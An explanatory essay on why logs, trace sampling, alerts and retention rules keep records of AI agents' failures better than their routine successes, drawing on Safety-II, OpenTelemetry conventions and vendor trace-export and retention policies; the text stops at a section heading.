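# Why logging and alerting record failures better than routine success, and what it would take to study successful AI work

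## What do logs and alerts do, and what does it mean to study success?

Programmers who build software for the public add code that records what the program did and when. Operators watch the resulting figures, and engineers consult the records when something breaks. All the data that a running system sends out about itself is called telemetry. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next step and carries it out through other software, also produce telemetry, mostly with tools that engineers built for finding faults.

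Logs and alerts record a lot about work that fails and fairly little about work that succeeds. What remains on record when an AI agent does everyday work well, and what can't people learn from its failures alone? What would they have to record to study the successes?

### One refund request

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that a kettle arrived cracked, and asks for a refund on order 48213. The shop passes the message to an AI agent. The agent looks up order 48213 and finds a pair of curtains that somebody else bought. It searches again by the customer's email address and finds a kettle under order 48231; the customer had swapped two digits. The agent then checks the purchase date against the shop's thirty-day rule, instructs the payment service to return £34 and sends a short apology. This eleven-second process is one run, meaning one attempt by an agent or other program at one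 task, from start to finish.

During the run, the software writes log messages. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for telemetry, defines a log as a timestamped message from a service or other component. A message usually also carries a log level, such as DEBUG, INFO, WARN or ERROR, which ranks its severity and which the system uses to decide whether to keep it. The kettle run might leave a single INFO line: refund issued, order 48231, £34. The lookup that returned the curtains worked as a lookup, so it produces no WARN or ERROR message.

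A metric is a number that the system measures repeatedly, such as refunds per minute or the average time to answer. OpenTelemetry's *Glossary* describes it as a series of data points over time, either raw or already aggregated. The kettle run adds one to the count of refunds and eleven seconds to the total used to calculate the average answer time. After that, nobody can distinguish it from any other refund by looking at the metrics.

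Most of the detail, if the system collects it, is in the trace, the linked record of all the steps in one run. Some papers on AI agents call this a trajectory. Each step is a span, with a start time, duration, status and attributes (labelled facts such as an order number). OpenTelemetry's *Overview* describes spans as linked from parent to child. Here the parent span covers the whole request, and its children cover the first lookup, the second lookup, the date check and the payment. A reader would see two lookups where most refunds have one, and could guess what had happened. Whether the reader could also learn why the agent rejected the first result depends on what the programmers chose to put in the attributes.

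People seldom read traces one by one. They watch a dashboard, a screen of charts drawn from metrics, and rely on alerts, which are rules that send somebody a message when a metric crosses a limit. For example, an alert might send a message when more than 2% of refund runs end in an error within five minutes. The kettle run doesn't visibly change any chart or trigger an alert. The system may give it an outcome label, which records whether the run succeeded and by what test. The label is probably "OK", and the test is probably that nothing crashed. The run is a routine success, an ordinary run that reaches an acceptable result and draws no special attention.

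### Safety-I and Safety-II

The idea that such runs deserve study comes from people who study accidents. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, named two ways of managing safety, Safety-I and Safety-II. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), a white paper for health care, defines Safety-I as the view that safety means as few things as possible going wrong. Its method, "find and fix", is to start from a failure or a known hazard, look for the cause, and then remove the cause or put a barrier in its way. Safety-II aims for as many things as possible to go right, and defines safety as the system's ability to function as required under varying conditions.

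Hollnagel and his co-authors argue that failures and successes have the same causes, so finding and fixing faults is not enough and success needs study too. In their view, no set of instructions covers every situation, because conditions vary and time and information are limited. People therefore adjust what they do, and the same limits make their adjustments approximate. These are usually good enough, but occasionally several combine in an unexpected way and cause an accident. On this account, an organisation that eliminates the adjustments will also lose the successes they produce. Hollnagel (2021), in *Safer Systems*, credits Ernst Mach with having written more than a century ago that "knowledge and error flow from the same mental sources".

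The kettle run contains an adjustment of this kind. Suppose the agent's instructions mention only the order number, and the agent decided on its own to search by email address when that number didn't work. Some weeks later, a customer who has bought two kettles mistypes an order number, and the agent makes the same search and refunds the wrong kettle. An engineer who has only the failed run will see an email search followed by a wrong refund, and may well forbid email searches. Customers who mistype a number would then stop getting the refunds that the search had made possible, and the engineer could not have learned about those customers from the record of failures.

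Hollnagel's claim that successes and failures share their sources extends to AI agents only by analogy. He and his co-authors write about people and organisations, and they accept that it makes sense to sort purely technical components into working and broken. A database is such a component. An AI agent is also a machine, but it fills gaps in its instructions much as a clerk does, and it may handle the same request differently the next time. Testing whether the claim holds for agents would require records of both their successes and their failures.

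Safety-II also changes which events get attention first. Investigators have limited time and spend it on incidents with serious consequences, on the unspoken assumption that they can learn more from worse accidents. Hollnagel and colleagues call this a mistake. They advise choosing events by how often they happen, because small, common events are easier to understand and change, and their costs may add up to more than those of a rare disaster. They would still investigate accidents, and they call Safety-I and Safety-II complementary. EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2013), the earlier version for air traffic management, asks for attention to the cases that go right as well as the one that goes wrong. Criticisms of the approach include *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (Verhagen, De Vos and Sujan, 2022) and *Safety III A Systems Approach to Safety* (2026), which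 presents Safety-II as the opposite of a systems engineering approach.

The advice rests on simple arithmetic. If a fraction *p* of all runs fails, there are (1 − *p*)/*p* successes for each failure. Hollnagel usually uses a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, which gives 9,999 successes per failure, and people managing safety don't ordinarily examine them. That rate is an illustration, and the ratio depends heavily on it. Hollnagel and colleagues put the failure rate for hospital patients at between a few percent and 10 percent, and at 10 percent there are only 9 successes per failure. An agent that fails one run in 50 has 49. The number of successes also overstates how much there is to learn from them, since thousands of refunds may differ in little except the customer's name.

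*Health Care*, a set of lecture slides (Hollnagel, 2017), gives a real case. About one blood sample in 2,000 ends up in a tube labeled with the wrong patient's details, and a set of Australian recommendations for preventing this has forty items. Hollnagel complains that people know so little about how the other 1,999 come out right. He describes the failures as a known numerator and the successes as a usually unknown denominator. Software is better off than hospitals here, because a counter of completed requests takes almost no resources to run and most services have one. The shop knows how many refunds went through, but not how they were completed successfully.

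### Why success is hard to see

In 1987, the American organisational psychologist Karl Weick called reliability a "dynamic non-event", a phrase safety researchers still quote. In *HRO and RE*, Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues (2019) find that its two halves describe different things. "Dynamic" refers to the work. Problems are under control only for the moment, and only because parts of the system keep changing to compensate. "Non-event" refers to the outcome, which is that no accident happens, and a constant outcome gives people nothing to pay attention to. A great deal of work can therefore show up only as a flat line on a chart. For example, a chart of twenty thousand easy refunds would look much the same as a chart of twenty thousand refunds that each needed a rescue halfway through, unless the rescues took noticeably longer.

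Hollnagel's slides also quote a further reason from Weick, that people often do not know how many mistakes they could have made but didn't. If the agent had refunded the curtains, the shop would probably have heard about it. The agent didn't, so there was no complaint to make anyone look into the near miss.

Hollnagel thinks the phrase "dynamic non-event" is clever but awkward, because nobody can count something that did not happen. He prefers to call safety a dynamic event, the event being that an activity goes well. Haavik and colleagues think that as a definition this is little more than a play on words, but that it reflects a different way of looking at safety, which attends to the work before the result. In telemetry, an alert fires only when a measurement departs from its normal level, so to study success, people have to treat each completed run as an event and give it its own record.

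They also ask who the work is invisible to. People who do a job know how they do it, but their managers and the designers of their tools often have little idea. A researcher who wants to understand ordinary nursing can therefore interview nurses or observe them on the ward. Researchers mostly can't do this with an AI agent. Nobody was watching during the kettle run. An engineer can submit the same request again, but the agent may handle it differently, and an agent asked a week later how it handled the case can do little more than guess unless it has the record of the run. Researchers have to rely on telemetry for what they would otherwise learn from interviews and observation.

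### Unwritten, discarded, unread

A success can go unnoticed because nobody recorded it, because a rule discarded the record, or because the record is stored but nobody reads it.

If a program doesn't record a successful step, there is nothing to recover later. The programmers may never have added an instruction to log the step, or the log level may be set so high that the program skips the message. Some systems use error-triggered capture, which records or saves detail only when an error or other fault signal occurs. In the kettle run, the comparison between a complaint about a kettle and an order for curtains is the most interesting step and the one most likely to go unrecorded. Human work has the same problem. A reader commenting on Surfing Complexity's *The normal work of creating reliability*, a blog post that applies Hollnagel and Weick to software, says that successful work leaves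 no artefact at all, and gives the example of an engineer who notices a fault in the afternoon and fixes it before it can wake anyone at night.

Systems discard traces mainly through sampling, which means keeping only some of them to save money. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* explains that when the large majority of requests succeed at an acceptable speed, engineers do not need every trace to understand the system. With head sampling, the system decides whether to keep a trace when the run starts, before anyone knows the outcome. It might keep a random 5% of all runs. Every run then has the same inclusion probability, the chance of being kept in the record, and the kept runs form a baseline sample, a random sample drawn without regard to outcome. This sample leaves out most successes but still represents them fairly. In a busy system, according to the same guide, 1% or less can represent the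 rest very accurately. With tail sampling, the system decides after the run ends, usually by rules that favour errors and slowness, such as "Always keep a trace that contains an error". The kettle run contains no errors, so unless eleven seconds counts as slow, its trace survives only if another rule keeps a share of ordinary runs.

Successes that were logged but never read are the easiest to recover because the record already exists, but few people are available to read it. The same Surfing Complexity post describes attention as limited, and says that people treat all-green indicators as permission to focus elsewhere. Surfing Complexity's *If you don’t examine what worked, how will you know what works?* adds that incidents are among the few occasions when an organisation will devote resources to looking closely at how work happens.

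These problems need different remedies. Someone has to make time to read an unread trace. Keeping a discarded trace would have required a different sampling rule when it ran, and capturing an unwritten step would have required a programmer to decide before the run that it was worth recording. An analyst can only read what was both recorded and kept. A shop that hires one to study its successful refunds may find that the sampler deleted the kettle trace within minutes, or that the trace is there but shows two lookups with no reason for the second.

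## How do log levels, error triggers and alerts decide what is kept?

The log level is the first filter that a message about a run has to pass.

### Severity levels

Most logging tools grade messages by severity, much as syslog does. Eric Allman wrote syslog in the 1980s for the mail program Sendmail, and other Unix programs soon adopted it. It has eight levels, numbered from 0 for the most severe: Emergency, Alert, Critical, Error, Warning, Notice, Informational and Debug. The first five describe trouble. Notice is for conditions that are normal but significant, Informational is for confirmation that the program is working as expected, and Debug is for detail that normally helps only with debugging. Apache Commons Logging, a library for the Java language, has three levels for trouble (fatal, error and warn) and three for everything else (info, debug and trace). Its guidance is to keep info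 messages, such as those about startup and shutdown, to a minimum because they appear on the operator's console.

An operator sets a threshold on the scale, and the software drops every message less severe than that. A threshold of Warning keeps only levels 0 to 4. Python's standard logging library defaults to Warning, which would drop the kettle run's single INFO line. A threshold of INFO would keep that line but drop any DEBUG message explaining the second lookup. Because DEBUG produces so much text, operators tend to turn it on only while they investigate a fault. Detailed logs of ordinary runs therefore probably come largely from periods when something was wrong.

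Log levels distinguish finely among failures but hardly at all among successes. By level alone, a programmer can separate a corrupted database from a failed payment, and a failed payment from one that needed a second try. But an easy refund and one that would have failed without intervention are both logged at INFO. The programmer could log the mismatched order in the second refund at WARN, a level whose uses in Commons Logging include "almost" errors. The message would then appear in a list of problems, and somebody would eventually try to get rid of it.

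Unix programmers had an older and stricter custom, which Eric Raymond calls the Rule of Silence in *Philosophy*, the opening chapter of his book on Unix programming: "When a program has nothing surprising to say, it should say nothing." Under a companion rule, a program that has to fail should "fail noisily and as soon as possible". The fuller text on Linuxtopia traces the custom to the slow printing terminals of 1969, on which every unnecessary line wasted the user's time. Raymond thinks there are still good reasons for it, because one program's output often becomes another's input and important information is hard to find among unnecessary output. The Unix file-copying command still prints nothing when it succeeds.

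The Rule of Silence covers what a program shows its user, so a program can follow it and still write a full log to disk. If the program also applies the rule to its log, an empty log could mean either that the program worked perfectly or that it never started.

### Where programmers put log statements

Programmers also log a good deal of normal execution, as a count at Microsoft shows. *Where Do Developers Log?* (Fu, Zhu and colleagues, 2014) examined two of the company's online services, with 2.5 million and 10.4 million lines of code, and sorted almost 119,000 log statements by the code around them. Statements that record unexpected situations (a failed check, a bad return value, or an exception, which is the signal a program raises when an operation fails) made up 53% of the total in the smaller service and 39% in the larger. The other 47% and 61% record normal execution, such as which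 branch the program took or that it had reached an important point. When 54 Microsoft developers ticked the kinds of logging they considered common, 81% ticked general observation points and 80% ticked exceptions.

These figures count lines of code, not messages. A statement on the main path executes on every run, while one in an error handler may execute once a month. So if the threshold is low enough, a healthy service's log will consist almost entirely of messages about normal execution.

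But developers write those messages mainly to diagnose failures. According to Fu and colleagues, developers use messages about unexpected situations to find where an error occurred, then use those about normal execution to trace its cause. About 96% of the developers in the survey regarded logs as a primary source for diagnosing problems. A programmer who writes logs for this purpose will record which branch the program took, because that helps locate a fault, but has little reason to record why the branch was a good choice. A log of the kettle run might therefore show the email search but not the comparison that led to it.

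Log statements are also sparse. *An Exploratory Study of Log Placement Recommendation in an Enterprise System* (2021) counted them in the production code of the payments company Adyen. Of 309,527 methods (named blocks of code that each do one job), 7.7% contained a log statement, and half of those contained only one. The statements appeared most often in if-else branches, followed by the catch clauses that handle exceptions. Most methods therefore log nothing, whether a run succeeds or fails.

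Some tools for placing log statements favour failures even more than programmers do. *Log-based software monitoring* (2019), a survey of research on logging, describes LogAdvisor, a 2015 system that learns from existing code where to suggest new statements. It covers exceptions and checks on returned values, both unexpected situations in the Microsoft classification, but not normal execution. The survey also cites a 2018 study of the open-source projects Hadoop and Camel, in which missing exception logging was a common reason for programmers to change their logging code later. Somebody who needs a message about a failure and can't find it will complain or add it, while a missing message about a success is much less likely to bother anyone.

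Even so, many failures go unlogged too, and researchers have worked for years to record more of them. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Ding Yuan and others which found that many failures in distributed systems such as Hadoop produced no log entry. *Be Conservative* (Yuan, Park and colleagues, 2012) presents Errlog, a tool that adds log statements to source code to make failures easier to diagnose. Errlog slowed programs by only 1.4%, and a controlled user study suggested that it could cut diagnosis time by 60.7%.

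Ouatiti and colleagues studied whether AI coding agents write logging code as people do. They compared 4,550 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) from agents with 3,276 from humans, across 81 open-source projects. The agents mostly logged failures as humans did. They used the ERROR level about as much as humans in 53% of projects, and in 58% they put a nearly identical share of their log statements in error-handling blocks. Humans most often exceeded the agents at the INFO level, which they used more in about 25% of projects. A manual inspection suggested that part of this gap came from humans writing more messages such as "operation completed". Humans also logged more inside loops in about a third of projects.

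The paper concludes that the models behind these agents use logging mainly to capture failures rather than to follow normal operation. This conclusion is somewhat stronger than the numbers support, since in three-quarters of the projects the agents used the INFO level about as much as the humans did, or more. The models were also from the generation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since replaced.

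Only 4.7% of the pull requests with visible instructions had instructions that mentioned logging. In 41 cases the instructions asked for more logging, and the agents added it in five. Most of those requests were in general instruction files that the agents may never have received, so the result doesn't prove that the agents ignored them. Still, a company that wants its coding agent to log how refunds succeed would be unwise to assume that a line in an instruction file is enough.

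### Capture that waits for an error

Crash dumps are a common form of error-triggered capture. When a program crashes, the operating system can save a copy of its memory for engineers to study, but it saves no such copy when a program finishes normally. Session-replay tools, which reconstruct what a user did on a web page, can work similarly, holding recent activity in memory and uploading it only if an error occurs. Researchers have extended the idea to traces, in what is called retroactive sampling. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Hindsight, as capturing the traces of unusual cases after a symptom has appeared.

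With error-triggered capture, the software may well hold the details of a successful run for a short time, but it overwrites them when no error occurs. Successful runs therefore have zero probability of being kept, and collecting for longer only adds more failures.

Head sampling treats failures and successes alike. The decision is usually calculated from the trace's ID, so the services handling a request all keep their part of the trace or all drop it. *Sampling Strategies*, a guide from the open-source search and monitoring project OpenSearch, suggests keeping 10% of traces for services with medium traffic, 1% for high traffic and 0.1% above 10,000 requests a second. Engineers who keep 1% lose 99 of every 100 failures, which is the main reason they turn to tail sampling.

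The same guide gives a basic set of tail-sampling rules, which is typical of the kind:

- `decision_wait: 30s` makes the sampler wait 30 seconds for a trace's spans to arrive before it applies the rules.
- `num_traces: 100000` limits the number of traces that it holds in memory at once.
- `expected_new_traces_per_sec: 1000` tells it how much memory to set aside. At this rate 30,000 traces arrive during the wait, so there is room for a surge.
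- `keep-errors` keeps every trace with the status ERROR.
- `keep-slow` keeps every trace that took longer than 5,000 milliseconds.
- `sample-rest` keeps a random 10% of what remains.

A trace is kept if it matches any of the last three rules. The trace of a run with an error is therefore always kept, and the trace of a fast run without one has a 10% chance of being kept.

These numbers suit web requests better than AI agents. The kettle run took eleven seconds, so `keep-slow` would save it, along with nearly every other refund the agent handles. An operator whose storage was filling up would probably raise the limit to a minute or so, and the kettle run would again have a one-in-ten chance of being saved.

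When an agent works on a task for an hour, a `decision_wait` of 30 seconds means the sampler decides whether to keep the trace based on the few spans that have arrived by then. An error in the fortieth minute comes too late to affect that decision. *Tail Sampling with OpenTelemetry*, a 2022 post on the OpenTelemetry blog, warns that spans which finish outside the window may be lost, leaving gaps in the trace. OpenSearch advises a longer wait for long-running work, but the sampler then holds more traces in memory.

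The configuration in the OpenTelemetry post keeps all traces with errors and a random 25% of the rest. Anyone who wants to study success depends on that random sample, but the post says that people who want only errors can remove the random rule. It also says that random traces can reveal other problems and give a broader view of how the software behaves. Without the random rule or a rule for slow traces, the configuration keeps no successful runs.

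Busy services often combine head and tail sampling. For more than 1,000 requests a second, OpenSearch suggests using head sampling to keep 5% of all traces, then tail rules to keep every error and every slow trace among those, plus 20% of the others. A failed run then has a 5% chance of being kept and an ordinary run has a 1% chance, so a system with a rule to keep all errors may still lose 95% of them.

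Another configuration in the guide divides a budget of 5,000 spans a second into 50% for errors, 30% for slow traces and 20% for everything else. Under a budget like this, an ordinary run's chance of being kept depends on how much other traffic arrives in the same second, so the chance is hard to work out afterwards.

### A thin record and a biased one

Suppose an agent completes 1,000,000 runs in a month and 5,000 of them end in an error. If the operator keeps all the errors and a random 1% of the other runs, it stores 5,000 failures and 9,950 successes. About a third of the stored runs are errors, compared with 0.5% of all runs. A random sample of the same size, 14,950 runs, would contain about 75 errors.

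| | All runs | All errors and 1% of the rest | Random sample of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 5,000 | 5,000 | about 75 |
| Successes | 995,000 | 9,950 | about 14,875 |
| Share that failed | 0.5% | 33.4% | about 0.5% |

Both stored records are thin, since each lacks more than 98% of the successes. Only the record that favours errors is also biased, meaning that its proportions differ systematically from those of the full million runs. The operator could store only about one run in 67, so any rule would have lost nearly all the successes, with or without this bias.

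Sparse sampling mainly hurts the study of rare events. If the agent makes a clever recovery in ten successful runs out of the million, a 1% sample has only about a one-in-ten chance of including any of them. Sparse sampling hardly matters for common kinds of success, because 9,950 traces are already more than most people will ever read.

Bias causes errors when someone treats the stored runs as if they were all the runs. Suppose the agent resorts to an email search in 2% of its successful runs and 30% of its failed ones. Email searches then occur in 19,900 successful runs and 1,500 failed ones, so about 7% of the runs with an email search fail. The store contains all 1,500 of those failures but only about 199 of the successes. An engineer who searches it will find that 88% of the runs with an email search failed, which would seem a strong reason to forbid email searches.

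The engineer could correct this by counting each stored success as a hundred, if someone had recorded the sampling rate. If the operator removed the random rule, no correction would be possible because no successes would be stored.

A rule for keeping slow runs also biases the sample of successes. Suppose that 20,000 of the 995,000 successful runs were slow, and that the sampler keeps all of them and 1% of the others. The store will then hold 20,000 slow successes and 9,750 faster ones, so about two-thirds of the recorded successes will be slow, compared with 2% of all successes. This will mislead anyone who reads them to learn how the agent usually works. The bias may be useful for other purposes. Recovering from a problem partway through a run takes time, so the slow successes probably include many runs in which the agent had to adjust. Of the common tail-sampling rules, the one for slowness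 is the most likely to select such runs, although engineers wrote it to find performance problems.

### What samplers keep, and what people then look for

Researchers who design new samplers often say they want the bias toward anomalous traces. *SampleHST* (Gias, Gao and colleagues, 2022) starts from the premise that only a few traces help with troubleshooting. Its sampler scores each trace by how rare its features are. It concentrates on anomalous traces when the storage budget is smaller than the expected share of anomalies, and gives normal traces more space only when the budget is larger.

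Gias and colleagues call the result representative because rare groups of traces get a fair share of the space. In OpenTelemetry's sampling guide, the word means that a small group accurately reflects a larger one. The biased record in the million-run example is close to representative in the first sense but far from it in the second, so readers need to know which sense is meant when a set of traces is called representative.

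In a comparison of tail-sampling methods, Wu and colleagues rate Perch, Sifter and TraceMesh as keeping over 80% of abnormal traces and under 1% of normal ones. They rate TraStrainer as also keeping over 80% of abnormal traces, but between 1% and 20% of normal ones. They use these ratings to argue for their own method, which stores some information about every run.

The paper's own experiments used looser conditions. Wu and colleagues injected faults into two test applications, a ticket-booking system and a social network, so that about 4% of the traces involved a problem. Every method had the same sampling budget, 15% of the data in one application and 25% in the other. Perch, Sifter and TraceMesh captured between 82% and 95% of the faulty spans, while uniform random sampling captured 15% and 25%, matching the budgets. But if only 4% of traces are faulty, a sampler with a 15% budget has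 to fill the rest with normal traces, and would keep roughly a tenth of them. The rating of under 1% therefore presumably applies to much smaller budgets. The share of ordinary work that is kept seems to depend on the budget at least as much as on the method.

In this research, "abnormal" can also mean unusual rather than failed. Sifter is more likely to keep traces whose path through the software is unusual, and Perch groups similar traces and takes some from each group. The kettle run's second lookup was unusual, so samplers like these might well keep its trace even though the run succeeded. They would be less likely to keep it if many customers mistyped their order numbers, because second lookups would then be common. Sampling for rarity can therefore catch an unusual rescue but may miss the adjustments an agent makes every day, which are the ones Hollnagel most wants people to study.

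*Mint* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports how often analysts at Alibaba, the online retailer and cloud provider, looked for traces that sampling had discarded. Over about 30 days in February and March 2024, when Alibaba combined head and tail sampling, an average of 27.17% of the traces they asked for were missing for this reason. In one case, analysts on 25 March needed particular requests from 21 March, and nobody could have known on 21 March which requests those would be.

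The miss rate covers all discarded traces, not just successful ones, so it doesn't measure how often analysts wanted a successful run. Some probably did want one to help explain a failure. Wu and colleagues explain that an engineer may find the cause of a slow request by comparing it with a similar request that finished normally, which is impossible if the sampler kept only the slow one.

The figure can also make the sampling rules look better or worse than they are. It leaves out the questions that analysts never asked because they knew the data would be gone. Yet the system kept only a portion of its traces, and nearly three-quarters of the ones analysts asked for were there, so the rules kept much of what they wanted. Those analysts worked in an organisation whose sampling rules, dashboards and habits all directed them towards faults. Someone studying how ordinary requests succeed would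 probably find more of the traces missing.

### What alerts and dashboards do to the record

A system can calculate the metrics behind its alerts and dashboards from all its runs before a sampler deletes any. OpenSearch tells users of its service maps to do this, because sampling first would make the rates, error counts and durations wrong.

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter by the company's reliability engineers, recommends four "golden signals" for anyone who can measure only four things about a service: latency (how long requests take), traffic (how much demand there is), errors (the rate at which requests fail) and saturation (how full the system is). It also recommends tracking the latency of successful and failed requests separately, because requests that fail quickly can make the average latency look better than it is. These signals distinguish one successful request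 from another only by how long it took.

Engineers at Google also use measurements from inside their programs, partly to detect failures that a retry has masked. When a request fails once and succeeds on the second attempt, the monitoring records part of how the success came about. The engineers want a warning of future trouble, and a count of retries is enough for that. But the count doesn't explain why the second attempt worked, and it wouldn't include the kettle run, in which no software component failed.

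According to the chapter, a page (an alert sent to an engineer's pager) should concern a new, urgent problem that the engineer can act on and that users already notice or soon will. Responding should require thought. Except in narrow security audits, engineers should never set up an alert merely because "something seems a bit weird". These limits are needed because people can react with urgency only a few times a day, and begin to skim or ignore alerts that come too often.

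Google learned this from Bigtable, one of its storage systems. The Bigtable team received so many alerts that it spent much of its time sorting through them, and it often missed the problems that affected users. It switched off the email alerts and temporarily relaxed its performance target, which gave it time to repair the underlying faults. By these standards, a routine success such as a completed refund should never page anyone.

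Google's advice to keep monitoring systems simple affects what data teams collect. Its chapter on monitoring describes signals that a team collects but doesn't show on any prebuilt dashboard or use in any alert as "candidates for removal". It says much the same of data collection that a team rarely uses, which for some teams means less than once a quarter. This advice concerns monitoring, and Google prefers to keep log analysis and detailed profiling in separate systems, where other data may survive. The chapter also lists long-term trends and comparisons between versions among the reasons to monitor, and both need data about successful requests. We can only guess how often teams delete measurements of successful work, but they could do so without anyone making a mistake.

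Suppose a programmer at the shop adds a counter of refunds in which the agent had to search by email address. A rise in this counter calls for no urgent action, so nobody adds an alert. The people who watch the dashboard are looking for outages, so nobody adds a chart. At the next clean-up, an engineer sees that nothing uses the counter and deletes it. If email searches later lead to a series of wrong refunds, somebody will restore the counter and add an alert, and the shop's figures on email searches will begin in the week the searches started to go wrong.

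## What is left on record when an AI agent does its work well?

By default, the trace of a successful agent run lists the steps in sequence and their timing, but leaves out the text the agent read and wrote. When an agent handles a customer's complaint, for example, the common format for agent telemetry makes it optional to record the complaint, the purchase the agent looked up and the reply it sent.

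### What the common format asks for

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* set out which attributes a span should have when a program calls a language model or an agent uses a tool. The span for a model call must include the kind of operation, such as chat, and the model's provider. The conventions also recommend including the model's name, the reason it stopped writing, and the number of input and output tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The software records instructions, messages, tool arguments and tool results only if somebody switches them on.

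The kettle run might involve five model calls and four tool calls. Its default trace would have a span for each, including both order lookups. If the shop built separate tools for searching by order number and by email address, the tool names would show that the agent changed its search method. If one tool does both, the two spans would look almost the same, because the difference is in the arguments.

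When a call ends in an error, the span must also have an attribute called `error.type`, with a value such as "timeout". The conventions have no matching attribute for a model or tool call that went well, so success appears only as the absence of an error. The closest thing is a finish reason of "stop", which means only that the model reached the end of its answer.

The conventions are also still changing. *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* (2026), a study by the AI security and governance company Kovrr, counted 188 stability labels in them, all marked "development". The only stable attributes on these spans are `error.type` and two that identify the server, which all come from OpenTelemetry's older general conventions. Their stability probably reflects their age more than a preference for errors. Even so, a search for errors is likely to keep working for years,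 while a search for successful uses of a particular tool could stop matching when somebody renames an attribute. Kovrr warns that such a search fails silently.

Kovrr also found no standard attribute for a human decision, such as approving a payment. If the agent's refunds are correct because a supervisor checks them, a trace that uses only the standard attributes won't show that. Four of the five agents that Kovrr tested do record approvals, but each uses its own attribute names.

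OpenTelemetry leaves out text by default because it is often sensitive and bulky, and because regulations may restrict who can store or see it. These reasons apply equally to successful and failed runs, so the default makes the record less detailed without biasing it towards failures. An engineer investigating a failed refund won't find the customer's message in the record, just as they wouldn't for a successful one.

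OpenTelemetry recommends that busy production systems store the text separately and put a reference to it on the span. Software that supports this should send the text to storage whether or not the sampler keeps the trace. A shop could then lose the kettle trace and still have the conversation. But the conventions don't yet describe a common way to record the references, so the shop would need its own way to match conversations to traces.

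### What Anthropic's products export

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, follows these conventions in a trace export released as a public beta on 14 October 2026. *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (Anthropic, 2026) says the export sends every agent turn, model call and tool use to the customer's own monitoring tool, with its latency, token counts and IDs. For agents that Anthropic hosts, and for direct calls to its models, someone must first add a destination in the settings.

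Digital Matters' *Claude OpenTelemetry Tracing Is in Beta* (2026), an article for web agencies, gives the default content setting as "Metadata only". It advises agencies to leave the "Full content" setting off until their client agrees in writing. It also says that traces sent from Anthropic's side don't cover tools that the customer's own program runs. The refund agent's order lookups are probably such tools. If so, the export in Anthropic's settings would give the shop a series of model calls with no lookups between them, unless the shop also traced its own code.

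Anthropic advises developers to review an agent's traces and to give the agent more access as it proves reliable. Developers can't judge reliability from errors alone, so those who follow this advice have to keep and read some ordinary successful runs.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, exports traces only if somebody turns them on, and even then they omit the text of prompts and the details of tool use by default. Three types of span get the status ERROR when they record a failure. All other spans end with the status UNSET, including the one that covers a user's whole request, whether the agent fixed the user's program or broke it. The model's replies appear in traces only in a more detailed mode, which Anthropic tells customers to use for debugging and not in production. As with DEBUG messages, the fullest records will therefore come mostly from periods when somebody was looking for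 a fault.

Claude Code records more about success than failure in one respect. Customers can choose to store the output of tools, but the software saves it only when a tool call returns without an error.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has similar defaults. Anthropic exports only metadata about the agent's work unless the customer chooses to include prompts and tool details. The metadata includes any errors that the model's interface returned. According to Anthropic's guide to monitoring Cowork, it also includes whether a person approved each tool action, rejected it or had already given permission.

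However, agents don't always follow their documented defaults. Kovrr found in tests that Cowork exported prompts in one version of the app but removed them in another, with the same administrator settings. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent exported prompts over an unencrypted connection, although its documentation said it wouldn't export anything over one. A team that wants to know what its agent records should therefore check the stored traces as well as the documentation.

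### How long a trace lasts

LangSmith, a tracing product from the company LangChain, deletes most traces after 14 days. LangChain's *Can I recover deleted traces in LangSmith?* says this is the default for all new traces, which customers can change, and that deleted traces cannot be recovered. Some traces are kept longer, for a period that LangChain limited to 180 days for new traces from cloud customers starting 14 September 2026.

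LangChain can keep a trace longer if an evaluator, a program that scores runs as they arrive, scores it, or if it matches an automation rule that the customer wrote. The customer's software can also send feedback on the run, such as a user's rating, with an explicit request to keep the trace longer. New evaluators and rules extend retention unless the customer opts out. LangChain says these traces are "fundamentally more interesting than other traces", and that it wants to charge much less for traces that may go unused.

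None of these events has to be an error. Using an evaluator to score every run would keep all the runs longer, good and bad. An older LangChain guide shows customers how to write a rule that keeps a random 10% of traces, which would give them a baseline sample that lasts for months. But customers write rules for what they already care about, and errors and complaints are the obvious candidates.

LangChain has also narrowed the list of actions that extend a trace's life. According to an earlier LangChain support article, adding any feedback to a trace or putting it in a queue for human review extended its life to 400 days. Under the current rules, neither the review queue nor notes and scores entered on LangSmith's own screens have this effect. An analyst could open the kettle trace, write a comment about the clever email search, and find the trace gone two weeks later. To save the run, the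 analyst would have to copy its inputs and outputs into a dataset, which LangSmith keeps indefinitely, but there would be little to copy if text capture had been off.

The monitoring company Datadog keeps production traces from AI agents for 15 days by default and for up to 90 days on other plans. Datadog's *Data Retention Periods* does not list a longer period for agent traces that contain an error. But the company's separate error-tracking product keeps an issue for a year after the last activity on it.

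Datadog also keeps some data longer if somebody has looked at it. An ordinary application trace that a person has viewed stays for the life of the account. A performance profile, which measures in detail where a program spends its time, is kept for eight days, or for a year if somebody opens it. Like LangSmith's, these rules depend on whether somebody looked at the data, not on whether something failed. They may still favor records of failure, since alerts and error lists direct most of people's attention to failures.

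Datadog and LangSmith both keep totals longer than traces. Datadog keeps metrics for 15 months, and LangSmith's charts stay accurate after the traces behind them are gone. A year after the kettle run, the shop could still find out how many refunds the agent completed that day.

By contrast, Langfuse, another tracing product, deletes nothing automatically unless the customer sets a limit, according to Langfuse's *Data Retention*. If the customer sets one, Langfuse deletes by age alone, so successes and failures last equally long. Customers who run the software on their own servers keep everything indefinitely by default. Cloud customers can see their data for 30 days, 90 days or three years, depending on what they pay.

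The law may also require some logs to be kept for longer. Kovrr cites a rule in the EU's AI Act that organisations using high-risk AI systems must keep their logs for at least six months, far longer than the defaults at LangSmith and Datadog. An agent that refunds kettles is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the rule probably wouldn't cover it.

### Two refunds, from start to finish

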